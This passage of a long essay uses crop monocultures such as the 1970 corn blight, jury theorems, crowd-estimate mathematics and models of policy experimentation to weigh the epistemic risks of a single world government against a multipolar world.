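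That form, race T, produces a toxin that the older race does not. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of race T in the Philippines to 1961. It appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Between February and June 1970 it spread through Florida, Georgia and other south-eastern states, and moist winds then carried its spores into the Corn Belt. By late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

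The 1 July forecast was 83.1 bushels an acre, but by December the estimate had fallen to 71.7. The crop was about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent, short of the 4.8 billion forecast, and some fields were almost entirely lost. Bauer's figure for the total loss includes the effects of a drought.

The loss was much smaller than the susceptible share of the crop. An epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a fungus able to attack it and suitable weather, and drought in the western Corn Belt limited the fungus. *Blight is right* (2012), a post on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog, compares national yields with their long-term trend and finds that the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more damage than the 1970 blight. The post still attributes the 1970 losses to uniformity, but questions whether genetic variety within a crop gives industrial farms much protection against bad weather.

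Farmers recovered by returning to the older corn with normal cytoplasm, which they could do only because seed for it had survived. They also needed good luck in 1971, when there was not enough resistant seed for everyone. Growers planted more of it than experts had expected, especially in the areas that had suffered most, but the fungus had survived the winter, and by late August about 55 percent of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infections. The national yield still set a record, which Bauer attributes mostly to cool, dry weather in the crucial weeks. By 1972 the change of seed was complete, and the disease was no longer a serious problem.

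### An enemy that adapts to the commonest type

Planting the same variety in every field does not make frost or drought more likely. If all the varieties are equally hardy on average, planting only one makes the harvest more volatile without lowering its average, just as a single decision-maker did for the ten regions.

When the threat is a living pest, uniformity can raise the average loss as well as its volatility. The US National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) notes that a pest in a field of one variety has only one genotype to overcome. A new strain that can attack the most common variety easily finds plants to infect, while a strain suited to a rare variety mostly lands on plants it cannot infect. The higher average loss gives even someone indifferent to risk a reason to avoid uniformity.

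The effect can be large because infections multiply. Suppose each infected plant would infect five others if all its neighbours were susceptible. One infection would lead to nearly 10 million new ones in the tenth round. If half the plants were resistant and spores landed at random, each infection would cause only 2.5 more on average, and there would be about 9,500 new infections in the tenth round, roughly a thousandth as many. If fewer than one plant in five were susceptible, the outbreak would die out.

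Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, tested mixed planting in Yunnan, China. Farmers planted mixtures in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten townships in 1999, apart from single-variety control plots. The mixtures combined glutinous rice, which is valuable but vulnerable to the fungal disease rice blast, with resistant hybrid rice. In the mixtures, the susceptible varieties had 94 percent less severe blast and 89 percent higher yields than in the control plots.

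The yield figure applies only to the susceptible rice, and disease control may not explain all of it. According to a summary by ECHO, an agricultural development organisation, the taller glutinous plants may also have caught more light in the mixture. Some combinations of varieties did not control blast. Even so, farmers had stopped using fungicides by the end of the experiment, and mixed planting later spread to 100,000 hectares in Yunnan, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute.

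Researchers and farm advisers organised this variety across whole townships. A single farmer who planted a mixture would still have received spores from the uniform fields nearby, so coordination probably made the mixtures more effective. An authority can create useful variety when it knows which disease it is fighting and which plants resist it. Choosing the right mixture is harder when nobody has seen the disease before.

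Experts disagree about whether the corn blight was an avoidable mistake. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (*Phytopathology*, 2024) puts the loss at about 16 percent and describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a useful technology, not a grievous error by breeders. Few genes chosen for convenience carry such a weakness. But Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* that a second fungus that attacked the same cytoplasm appeared at about the same time. They also found the genes for race T's toxin in ancestral species, which suggests that the toxin is far older than the corn. Tens of millions of acres of T-cytoplasm corn may have made an old toxin useful, so that the fungus did not need to evolve a new one.

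Researchers once predicted a crop epidemic from genetic uniformity. In 1972, the National Research Council warned that American dry beans had a dangerously narrow genetic base. A contributor to that report then compared bean varieties on 36 traits, took into account the area planted with each, and identified the pinto beans of Colorado and Wyoming as being at the greatest risk. Within five growing seasons, a fungal rust struck them, and yields in the region fell by 25 to 50 percent in 1981 and 1982. The Council's later report calls this successful prediction unique. Many other uniform crops of the period suffered no comparable disaster.

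The Irish potato famine was different because the blight did not have to adapt to Irish fields to destroy them. Potatoes had grown in Ireland without late blight until the disease arrived from abroad in 1845. Growing more kinds of potato would not necessarily have helped, since the blight also ruined harvests in Belgium and the Netherlands. About a million people died in Ireland because so many of the poor ate little else. Sidik's *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* reports that the corn blight destroyed more calories than the Irish blight did. But the loss of the uniform corn crop did not cause a famine, because Americans fed most of their corn to animals and had plenty of other crops to eat.

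### Why farmers still plant uniform crops

Farmers still grow uniform crops despite the danger, partly because breeders make the fastest progress by crossing their best existing lines, which tend to be related. The National Research Council reports that better varieties account for about half of the increase in American yields over the preceding thirty to fifty years. Uniform plants are also easier to harvest by machine and to process.

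Planting a uniform crop may be worth the risk. If uniformity caused the loss of 15 percent of the harvest once every fifty years, the average loss would be 0.3 percent of output a year. Any larger gain in yield would outweigh that loss, provided that the country could get through the bad year and plant again. The calculation comes out very differently if recovery might be impossible, as it might be for a civilisation with no outsiders to help it.

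In a 1981 survey, 64 percent of American maize breeders thought genetic vulnerability was not a serious problem in their crop, and only 5 percent thought it was. Among wheat breeders, a quarter called the problem serious and half had some concern. The maize breeders believed they could replace a failing variety before farmers lost much. Their industry changed its varieties every few years, watched for new diseases, kept many advanced lines in reserve and could bring in seed from anywhere in the world.

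Farmers can also protect a uniform crop by spraying it, without making the plants more varied. This is the most direct reply to the argument from monocultures. A technically advanced singleton might likewise rely on detecting and treating failures, and accept much uniformity in return for efficiency.

That reply is convincing for familiar threats but less so for new ones, since fungi can also evolve resistance to fungicides, and treatments take time to develop. These defences also come from outside the field. When the corn failed in 1970, the laboratories, seed stores and other farms that could supply a remedy were still working. A singleton's mistaken policy could damage the institutions needed to notice and repair the mistake, for example if the people checking the policy believed the same false theory it was based on.

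People don't always use a remedy that is available. Indian experts withdrew their recommendation for the popular wheat Sonalika because it was susceptible to leaf rust, but farmers kept planting it over vast areas because it ripened early and had grain of the right colour. In parts of the American High Plains, susceptible pinto beans still covered 40 percent of the pinto acreage several years after the epidemic.

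### What a policy has in common with a susceptibility gene

T cytoplasm was dangerous because it carried a hidden weakness unrelated to the reason for adopting it, and because it was present in varieties that otherwise differed. Policies can have both features. Hundreds of ministries might use the same accounting software or risk formula even if their laws and leaders had nothing in common. The Basel rules on bank capital arguably worked this way. The number of governments would then overstate the diversity of their policies, just as the number of names on bags of hybrid seed overstated the diversity of the seed. The National Research Council notes that many of those bags contained closely related lines.

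Uniformity is harmful only when the shared traits include a weakness, so variety in other traits offers no protection. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but nearly all of them were susceptible to an imported fungus, which virtually destroyed the species. *Blight is right* makes the same point about corn, where protection depends on variety in the genes that matter for a particular threat. With governments, nobody knows beforehand which features will matter.

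Policies most resemble a crop facing a fungus when they face an intelligent opponent. If every country used the same system to detect fraud or protect its computers, a criminal who learned to defeat it could use the method everywhere, and would have a much larger reward for trying. But an earthquake does not become more likely because all countries share a building code, so the only risk of a common code is that it has a flaw. Variety can also help opponents, as when companies avoid tax by moving profits between countries with different rules. A single world tax code would prevent this.

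A legislature can repeal a bad law mid-year, but a farmer whose corn sickens in July can't give it a new cytoplasm. A uniform policy is therefore less dangerous than a uniform crop if people recognise when it fails. Failure is easy to recognise in corn because blight can kill a susceptible plant within 10 to 14 days and everyone agrees that a smaller harvest is worse. The harm from a bad school curriculum or pension system may take decades to appear, and people may never agree on what caused it or even on whether it is harm.

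The crop failures are clearer evidence against uniformity than against central authority. American seed companies competed with one another, and most chose T cytoplasm because it saved labour, not because anyone ordered them to, much as banks that each reduced their own risk ended up with the same portfolio. Separate countries did not reliably learn from one another's experience. American companies continued to rely on T cytoplasm after race T was discovered in the Philippines. According to *Recent advances in the population biology and management of maize*, South African breeders withdrew it only after an outbreak in their own country in 1974, four years after the American epidemic.

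## When many judgments share the same error

Wide consultation gives a government a better chance of finding a hidden flaw, like the one in T cytoplasm, before it acts. A world government could consult billions of people, but how much it would learn from them depends on whether they make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved the basic result about majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

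Suppose 101 people vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, and the number is usually within about five of that. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes is more than ten below average, which happens about 2 percent of the time. So the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

Now the voters share a newspaper that is also right 60 percent of the time. They all follow it in 30 percent of cases and judge for themselves in the rest. Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right in only 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 60, or about 87 percent of cases.

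The majority does much worse if each voter separately has a 30 percent chance of copying the newspaper, so that about three in ten copy it on every question. When the newspaper is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring it and judging correctly, which has a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6). The majority is therefore nearly always wrong when the newspaper is wrong, and is right only about 62 percent of the time overall.

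| How voters use the newspaper | Correlation between two voters | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Each separately copies it 10% of the time | 0.01 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| Each separately copies it 30% of the time | 0.09 | 62% | 60% |
| All copy it together in 30% of cases | 0.3 | 87% | 88% |

When voters each copy the newspaper separately, any two voters' errors are less correlated than when all copy it together. But separate copying does more harm, because the newspaper's answer can then tip the result on every question. As with the regions that shared a false economic theory, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often the whole group fails.

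In this example, if voters copy the newspaper less than one time in six, each is still more likely to be right than wrong when the newspaper is wrong, so a large enough electorate will reach the right answer. Above that rate, a larger electorate only repeats the newspaper's errors more reliably. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) generalizes this limit to many options and voters of unequal competence.

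Condorcet's conclusion can hold even when voters are somewhat correlated. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that a very large majority is almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extends the result to averages and to votes among several options, provided that the average correlation approaches zero as the population grows. This can happen when people influence one another through a sparse social network, or when they deliberate and nobody has too much influence.

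Pivato cites a 2004 model by Franz Dietrich and Christian List in which everyone relies on the same few sources, and even a vast population is no more reliable than those sources combined. If three independent newspapers are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time, and a billion readers who know nothing else can do no better.

Secret ballots stop voters from copying one another's votes, but they don't prevent shared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters still share evidence, concepts and methods, and may all be sitting in the same hot room. Suppose the evidence is sound on 70 percent of questions, where each voter is right 75 percent of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right only 25 percent of the time. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority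 of a large group is right only on the 70 percent of questions where the evidence is sound. Adding voters doesn't help on the other 30 percent, because the misleading evidence leads most of them to the wrong answer.

The theorem also requires a question that has a correct answer before anyone votes, such as whether a dam will hold. But whether to spend more on health care depends partly on values, and philosophers disagree about whether values can be correct. If they can, and most people hold the same mistaken ones, a vote will confirm the mistake.

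### Averaging good and bad estimates

Many decisions depend on estimating a number, such as how many fish a harbour's boats can safely catch. In the classic example of a good group estimate, about eight hundred people at a county fair guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that their median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1 percent of the true weight.

An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem relates the error of an average to the spread of the estimates. Let the true value be t, the individual estimates x, and their average c. Each person's error has two parts:

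x − t = (x − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives (x − c)², (c − t)² and a cross term, 2(x − c)(c − t). When we average over everyone, the cross term disappears, because the deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three people estimate a true value of 100 as 90, 100 and 120. Their average is 103.3, with a squared error of about 11. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 400, which average about 167, and the variance of the estimates is about 156. The identity holds, since the average squared error minus the variance equals the squared error of the average (167 − 156 = 11).

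Adding diversity doesn't always make a group's average more accurate, because a new guess can change both terms on the right. If a fourth person guesses 160, the variance rises from 156 to 719, but the average squared error rises more, from 167 to 1,025, so the squared error of the average increases from 11 to 306.

If the fourth person guesses 80 instead, the average becomes 97.5 and its squared error falls to about 6. That guess is as far off as the worst of the original three, but it is too low, while the group's average was too high. A poor estimate can improve an average when it offsets an error the others share. Asking the same person twice usually helps less, because the second answer tends to repeat much of the first error.

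In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) objects that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity. If everyone is accurate, the average must be accurate too, but diversity doesn't guarantee an accurate average, since widely scattered estimates can all be too high.

### A random team against the best team

People solving a problem together can build on each other's progress as well as cancel each other's errors. Suppose a government has four possible policies, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100, and starts with the worst. One adviser knows how to get from 25 to 50 and from 75 to 100, but alone would get stuck at 50. Another knows only how to get from 50 to 75, and alone would never leave 25. Working in turn, they reach 100. Page stresses in *Making the Difference* that such gains come from combining tools, not from spreading risk.

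The best-known argument for diverse teams builds on this. In a computer experiment, Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, found that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They used a loop of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100, where higher points stand for better answers. Each solver has three different numbers between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. It checks the points that many steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, until nobody can improve the answer.

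Across a thousand random landscapes, nine randomly chosen solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine best. The random team won 97.6 percent of the time. The best solvers had much in common. On one landscape, all nine used both 4 and 12, so where one got stuck, the others often did too.

Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gives a counterexample to the theorem as stated and argues that the corrected version is trivial. Suppose a pool of 10,000 solvers contains six kinds. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include every kind, and by assumption all the kinds together always find the best answer. The best fifty will almost certainly be copies of the single best kind, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random fifty therefore do better, but an employer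 choosing the best real applicants would not end up with fifty identical people.

Thompson reproduced the computer result but disputed its explanation. She built teams that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the experiment illustrated the benefits of randomness.

According to Grim and his co-authors, Page showed in 2015 that the error in the theorem is easy to fix, and Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that the other objections do little harm to the way political theorists use the result. Grim and his co-authors add that some diverse teams do regularly beat random ones. Romaniega answers the defenders by deriving odd consequences from the theorem's assumptions, such as that the random team always agrees on the right answer. Under assumptions Romaniega considers more realistic, including no copies,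 the more able team beats the random one.

The computer result is sounder than the theorem, but it doesn't hold for every kind of problem. On a random landscape, the solvers that do best on one problem have no advantage on the next, so Grim and colleagues call them lucky rather than expert. When they made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, skill carried over between problems and the best performers beat the random team. An earlier version of their paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reports that random teams beat the best performers again when solvers could draw on a larger range of numbers. Mixed teams of experts and random solvers did especially well when all members searched at once. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models don't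 reliably show when.

Suppose voters are choosing among several policies. On average, each voter is 50 percentage points more likely to back the right policy than any given wrong one, but copies an opinion leader 20 percent of the time. By Karge's formula, reducing copying to just under 15 percent protects the group against a misleading leader about as well as raising the 50-point margin to 60. This comparison uses worst-case guarantees, so the actual trade-off may differ.

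The solvers in Hong and Page's model search in different ways, but they all use the same standard to judge which answers are better. A diverse team of this kind would therefore not correct a faulty standard, such as judging fishing rules by this year's catch alone.

### Seeing other people's answers

People usually hear other opinions before they give their own. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how this affects group estimates by having 144 students answer factual questions about geography and crime five times each. Between rounds, some students learned the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and others got no information. According to *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019), the estimates of students who learned about other people's answers converged, but the group became no more accurate. The truth also tended to end up near the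 edge of the range of answers.

The diversity prediction theorem explains this. Suppose the true value is 100, and the people who guessed 90, 100 and 120 all switch to their average of 103.3. The average squared error falls from 167 to 11, so their guesses are better on average. The variance falls to zero, but the group's average is as wrong as before. The three people now agree, and the true value is outside the range of their guesses. A government that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would become more confident without gaining any new information.

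Influence can also help. In a 2017 experiment, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola placed people in 34 groups of 40. In some groups, a few people in central positions influenced everyone else, and the group's accuracy depended on whether those few were right. In groups where everyone had equal influence, the average estimate became more accurate after people communicated. The more accurate participants tended to change their answers less, so the others moved towards them. If the person who guessed 100 keeps that answer while the other two move halfway to the average, the average improves from 103.3 to 102.8.

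Simoiu and her co-authors ran a larger test, with 1,707 people and 1,000 questions on 50 topics. They showed some participants the group's current answer, and others the three latest or the three most confident answers. Only showing the group's current answer did clear harm, cutting the share of multiple-choice questions the group got right from 72 to 67 percent. On numerical questions the evidence is mixed. The group ranked slightly lower among individual participants, but its average error fell from 22 to 19 percent.

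Much of the harm came from bad luck at the start. The first three people to answer each question saw nobody else's answer, and when they happened to do badly, groups that saw the running result did not recover, while the other groups did. A world government that published a running tally of global opinion would risk the same problem, but it could easily avoid it by collecting all the answers before publishing any.

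Comparing separate groups can also show how much of a result is luck. In an experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, more than 14,000 people downloaded songs by unknown bands, and many of them could see what earlier visitors to their own copy of the site had chosen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise the hits varied from copy to copy. Someone who saw only one copy might have assumed its hits were the best songs.

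### When everyone adopts the better judge

Decision-makers can also share an error because each has sensibly chosen the best adviser available. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this in 2021, using the example of algorithms that rank job applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise evaluators would.

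Suppose two employers each have one job to fill, and only one of the three applicants is good. Each employer can use its own human judge, who ranks the good applicant first 60 percent of the time, or a shared algorithm, which does so 70 percent of the time. When a judge or the algorithm gets it wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be ranked second or third. A coin toss decides which employer chooses first, and the other picks from the remaining two.

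If both use human judges, the employer choosing first finds the good applicant 60 percent of the time. When it fails, the second employer's judge has a 70 percent chance of ranking the good applicant above the remaining weak one. Together they hire the good applicant 88 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second employer gets the next name on the same list, so it corrects only half of the algorithm's mistakes, and together they hire the good applicant 85 percent of the time.

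| | Chance that each employer hires the good applicant |
|---|---|
| Both use human judges | 44% each |
| One uses the algorithm | 50.5% with the algorithm, 40.5% with the human judge |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% each |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Like the banks that diversified in the same way, each employer makes a choice that is sound for itself but removes a check on the other's mistakes.

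The loss here is small, and both employers would gain by using the algorithm if it ranked the good applicant first more than 76 percent of the time. A shared method is therefore harmful only when its advantage in accuracy is too small to make up for the lost second opinion. Cohen and colleagues also cite Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2024), who found that a shared algorithm can help applicants identify suitable matches, though it makes outcomes more variable for high-risk applicants.

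Running the same method again doesn't always provide a second opinion. If a data set contains nobody from a small group of qualified people, every model trained on it may reject everyone in that group. Cohen and her co-authors prove that in the worst case only more data will help. Ten government departments that study the same faulty census would have the same problem.

### Good advice and a single decision

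A world government could avoid many of these errors by using several sources, collecting all opinions before publishing any, and keeping some experts apart from the rest. It might well do this better than most states. But even with better advice, it would still apply one answer everywhere.

Suppose 110 independent advisers are each right 60 percent of the time about whether a policy would either work in every region or fail in every region. If ten states each consult a different eleven advisers and follow the majority, each state is right about 75 percent of the time. A world government that follows the majority of all 110 is right about 98 percent of the time. On average, the policy is wrong for about 2 percent of the world under the world government and 25 percent under the separate states. But the world government is wrong everywhere about one time in fifty, while the chance that all ten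 states are wrong at once is about one in a million.

The states could also pool their advice. If all ten consulted the same 110 advisers and followed the majority, each would be right 98 percent of the time, like the world government, and all ten would be wrong together the other 2 percent.

If one state relied on eleven other independent advisers, the chance of everyone being wrong would fall to about one in 200, but that state would be wrong a quarter of the time. In a multipolar world, a state can do this simply because it distrusts the majority. To get the same protection, a world government would have to let a region act on advice that the central government had good reason to think was worse.

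## How separate trials produce and spread better policies

A region that acts on advice most people reject will sometimes turn out to be right, and other regions can then copy its policy. Separate decisions can make it less likely that every region fails together. They can also raise the average result, because governments can keep the policies that worked and drop the rest.

Suppose ten regions each design their own job-training programme, and that such programmes raise workers' earnings by 5 percent on average, with results that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single authority that designed one programme for all ten regions would expect a gain of 5 percent. If the regions try ten independent programmes, the best one will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so all ten regions can expect a gain of about 20 percent once they copy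 it. That gain is also more predictable, because the best of ten programmes has a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 10 for a single programme.

Correlation shrinks this gain. We can again split each result into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part raises or lowers all ten results equally, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer one programme to another. Only the regions' own parts differ, and their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). The best of ten therefore beats the average by:

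expected gain = 1.54 × σ√(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.7, the gain falls to 0.84 standard deviations, which is what three independent trials would give.

| Correlation (ρ) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 2.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

*Expected gain over the average, in standard deviations*

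Moderate correlation between regions weakens learning from trials much less than it weakens risk spreading. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred regions spread risk only as well as about five independent ones, but they keep 89 percent of the gain they would get from copying the best region if all were independent. This gain also keeps growing without limit as regions are added, but slowly. Going from ten regions to a hundred adds less than one standard deviation.

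However, copying the best programme can't remove an error that all the programmes share. If all ten train people for jobs that are about to disappear, regions that copy the best one will do the same. Local circumstances also reduce what other regions can gain. If half the variance in results comes from things like a new factory that happened to be hiring, regions that copy the winner gain only half as much on average. And once every region runs the same programme, all of them are exposed to any hidden weakness it has, as American farmers were with T-cytoplasm corn.

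### Laboratories of democracy

The idea that societies learn from each other's experiments is older than these calculations. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try "experiments of living", because nobody can know which ways of life are best until someone has lived them. He thought Europe owed its progress to the variety of paths its peoples had taken. He also wanted a central body to collect what each locality had learned and pass it on to the rest, while leaving as much power as possible with the localities.

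The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about markets in a 1968 lecture on competition as a "discovery procedure". If we knew beforehand which firm would make the best product, we could appoint it, just as nobody would hold a race whose winner was certain. Hayek admitted that this makes the theory hard to test, since we can't compare what competition discovered with everything it might have discovered. Governments also face less pressure than firms to abandon what doesn't work. A firm that keeps making a bad product usually closes, but a country can keep a bad pension law for decades.

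In American law, the argument is associated with Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let officials refuse a licence to new ice sellers if existing ones already met the demand. Brandeis dissented, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Oklahoma law would have restricted the kind of competition that Hayek valued. Cai and Treisman (2007) write in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that Brandeis's remark has since been used to defend the states' freedom to set policy on matters as different as assisted suicide, medical marijuana and jury trials.

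Brandeis was right about failures that stay within one state, such as a shortage of ice in Tulsa, but a state that experimented with lax rules for pathogen research would put the whole country at risk.

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, raise two other objections. An experiment that poses no risk to the rest of the country may not benefit it either. And if information crosses borders freely, states don't need to belong to a federation to learn from one another. The second objection supports the case for a multipolar world, since sovereign countries can also learn from one another's experiments, but it doesn't show whether they will run enough of them.

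### Waiting for someone else to try

Governments can't patent policies such as pension laws, so every other country can copy a successful trial for free. The country that runs the trial pays for it and bears the embarrassment if it fails. Susan Rose-Ackerman, an economist and legal scholar, showed in 1980 that this imbalance gives politicians who want to be re-elected less reason to experiment.

Suppose a trial costs a region $30 million and has an even chance of producing a policy worth $100 million to each region that uses it. A region on its own expects to gain $50 million, so it runs the trial. If a neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only if the neighbour's fails and the second succeeds. The chance of that is one in four, so the second trial is worth $25 million to the region that pays for it. That is less than the trial costs, so the region is better off waiting.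 But both regions could use the policy, so the second trial is worth $50 million to the two of them together, which is well above its cost.

The gap widens as more regions join. Ten regions would do best as a group by running five trials, which would give them a 97 percent chance of at least one success. But once one region has started a trial, none of the others has a reason to start a second, so the chance stays at 50 percent. An authority that counted the benefits to all ten would pay for all five trials. This is an advantage of a singleton, and it grows with the number of people who could use the result.

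Governments do experiment despite the incentive to free-ride, some because their leaders believe in their policies and others because they can't wait for someone else to go first. Callander and Harstad argue that free-riding is a smaller problem when regions want different policies. A country that wants a market-based health service learns less from a neighbour's experiment with a state-run one, so it has more reason to run its own.

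Callander and Harstad also found that regions can experiment with policies that are too different from each other. In their model, two districts each choose a type of policy, such as how redistributive a health reform should be, and then decide whether to pay for an experiment with it. A success raises the value of that policy for anyone who adopts it, but a district benefits less from a policy that is far from what it wants. The districts would do best together by experimenting with policies somewhat closer to each other's preferences, so that each could use the other's success. Instead, each deliberately picks a policy that its neighbour will dislike, even if it likes that policy less itself, so that the neighbour has to run its own experiment.

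The districts in this model adopt diverse policies, but they do so to prevent others from learning. Copying the best policy would gain little, even if the policies' errors were independent.

Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central government to let the districts experiment and later impose one of their policies on everyone. The districts then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can give them more reason to experiment and to choose policies that suit their neighbours. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2015), Callander calls the ideal a "clumsy central government" because it nudges the states in the same direction without being able to dictate much. Imposing one policy is wasteful in itself, since some districts must accept a policy they like less than their own. The model also requires an authority with the power to impose the winning policy. Sovereign states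 have no such authority above them, and a singleton that used this power every time would end the variety that made the contest useful.

A central government may also experiment badly. In the published version of their article (2009), Cai and Treisman conclude that decentralised governments tend to experiment too little and elected central governments too much, which is roughly the reverse of the usual view. National politicians need only a majority, and the policies that attract one may impose risks on everyone else that outweigh the benefits. These results come from a model of elections, so they are weak evidence about a world government without elections. But they do undermine the assumption that a central authority will be timid and uniform.

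### When everyone copies too soon

Copying spreads good policies, but it can also end the search for better ones. In 1991, the organisation theorist James March described this as a conflict between exploration (trying new possibilities) and exploitation (using and refining what already works). Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to do too much of it.

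March built a model of an organisation with official beliefs, some true and some false. Members adopt the official beliefs, and the organisation revises those beliefs by learning from members who know better. The organisation ended up knowing more when members conformed slowly than when they conformed quickly, because it had longer to learn from those who disagreed with it before they adopted its errors.

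In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people solving a problem while connected by a network. Each person copied the most successful neighbour, or tried a small change if no neighbour was doing better. Networks that spread information quickly did well at first but settled on worse solutions in the long run than slower ones. In the fast networks, everyone soon copied the best early answer, which was often a local peak, meaning that no small change would improve it even though much better answers existed elsewhere.

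Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, studied the same danger in groups that must decide which of two methods is better. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with the example of doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one. The old drug works 50 percent of the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors don't know whether its success rate is 50.1 or 49.9 percent. In each round, every doctor gives a thousand patients the drug they think is better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with.

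In Zollman's model, doctors can learn about a new drug only from the results of those who prescribe it. If every doctor sees all the results, an unlucky run can lead them all to stop prescribing the drug, and they never discover their mistake. If each sees only two neighbours' results, a few are likely to keep using the drug long enough to show that it works. Zollman therefore found that these sparse networks were slower but more often right.

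Rosenstock and her co-authors repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors, the advantage of the sparse network fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. It also shrank when there were more doctors or when they collected more data before comparing results. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1 percent, the fully connected group chose the better drug 99.12 percent of the time and the sparse group 100 percent. But the sparse group took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

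Limiting communication therefore helps only when the truth is hard to find, and then the group can take a very long time to find it. Governments probably face such problems, because most policies have small effects and each country provides only one noisy result. But with about two hundred countries and one round per year, the connected group would settle the question in 20 years and the sparse group in 2,000. Few people would accept that delay to reduce the risk of error by less than 1 percentage point.

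Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as demanding more evidence before abandoning a method, or having some people keep trying the method that looks worse. Zollman had also found that stubborn beliefs can keep a group from settling too early. But in his simulations, groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman's main historical example, research on peptic ulcers, has not held up well. Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed stomach acid. On the usual account, doctors abandoned the bacterial theory after 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none. On this account, he missed them because his method was unsuited to detecting them. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*,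 searched the English-language research from the ten years before Palmer's study and found that scientists had already largely given up on the theory. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, others had failed to replicate their results, and surgery to reduce acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find other cases in which too much communication led scientists to the wrong conclusion.

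### Experiments with real groups

Experiments with people have had conflicting results. The clearest evidence for slow networks comes from *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), in which 180 data scientists built statistical models. One task was to predict a large company's weekly sales using any combination of 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, participants could add or remove a variable, or copy someone else's model. In some groups everyone saw the group's four best models, while in others each person saw only the models of four neighbours.

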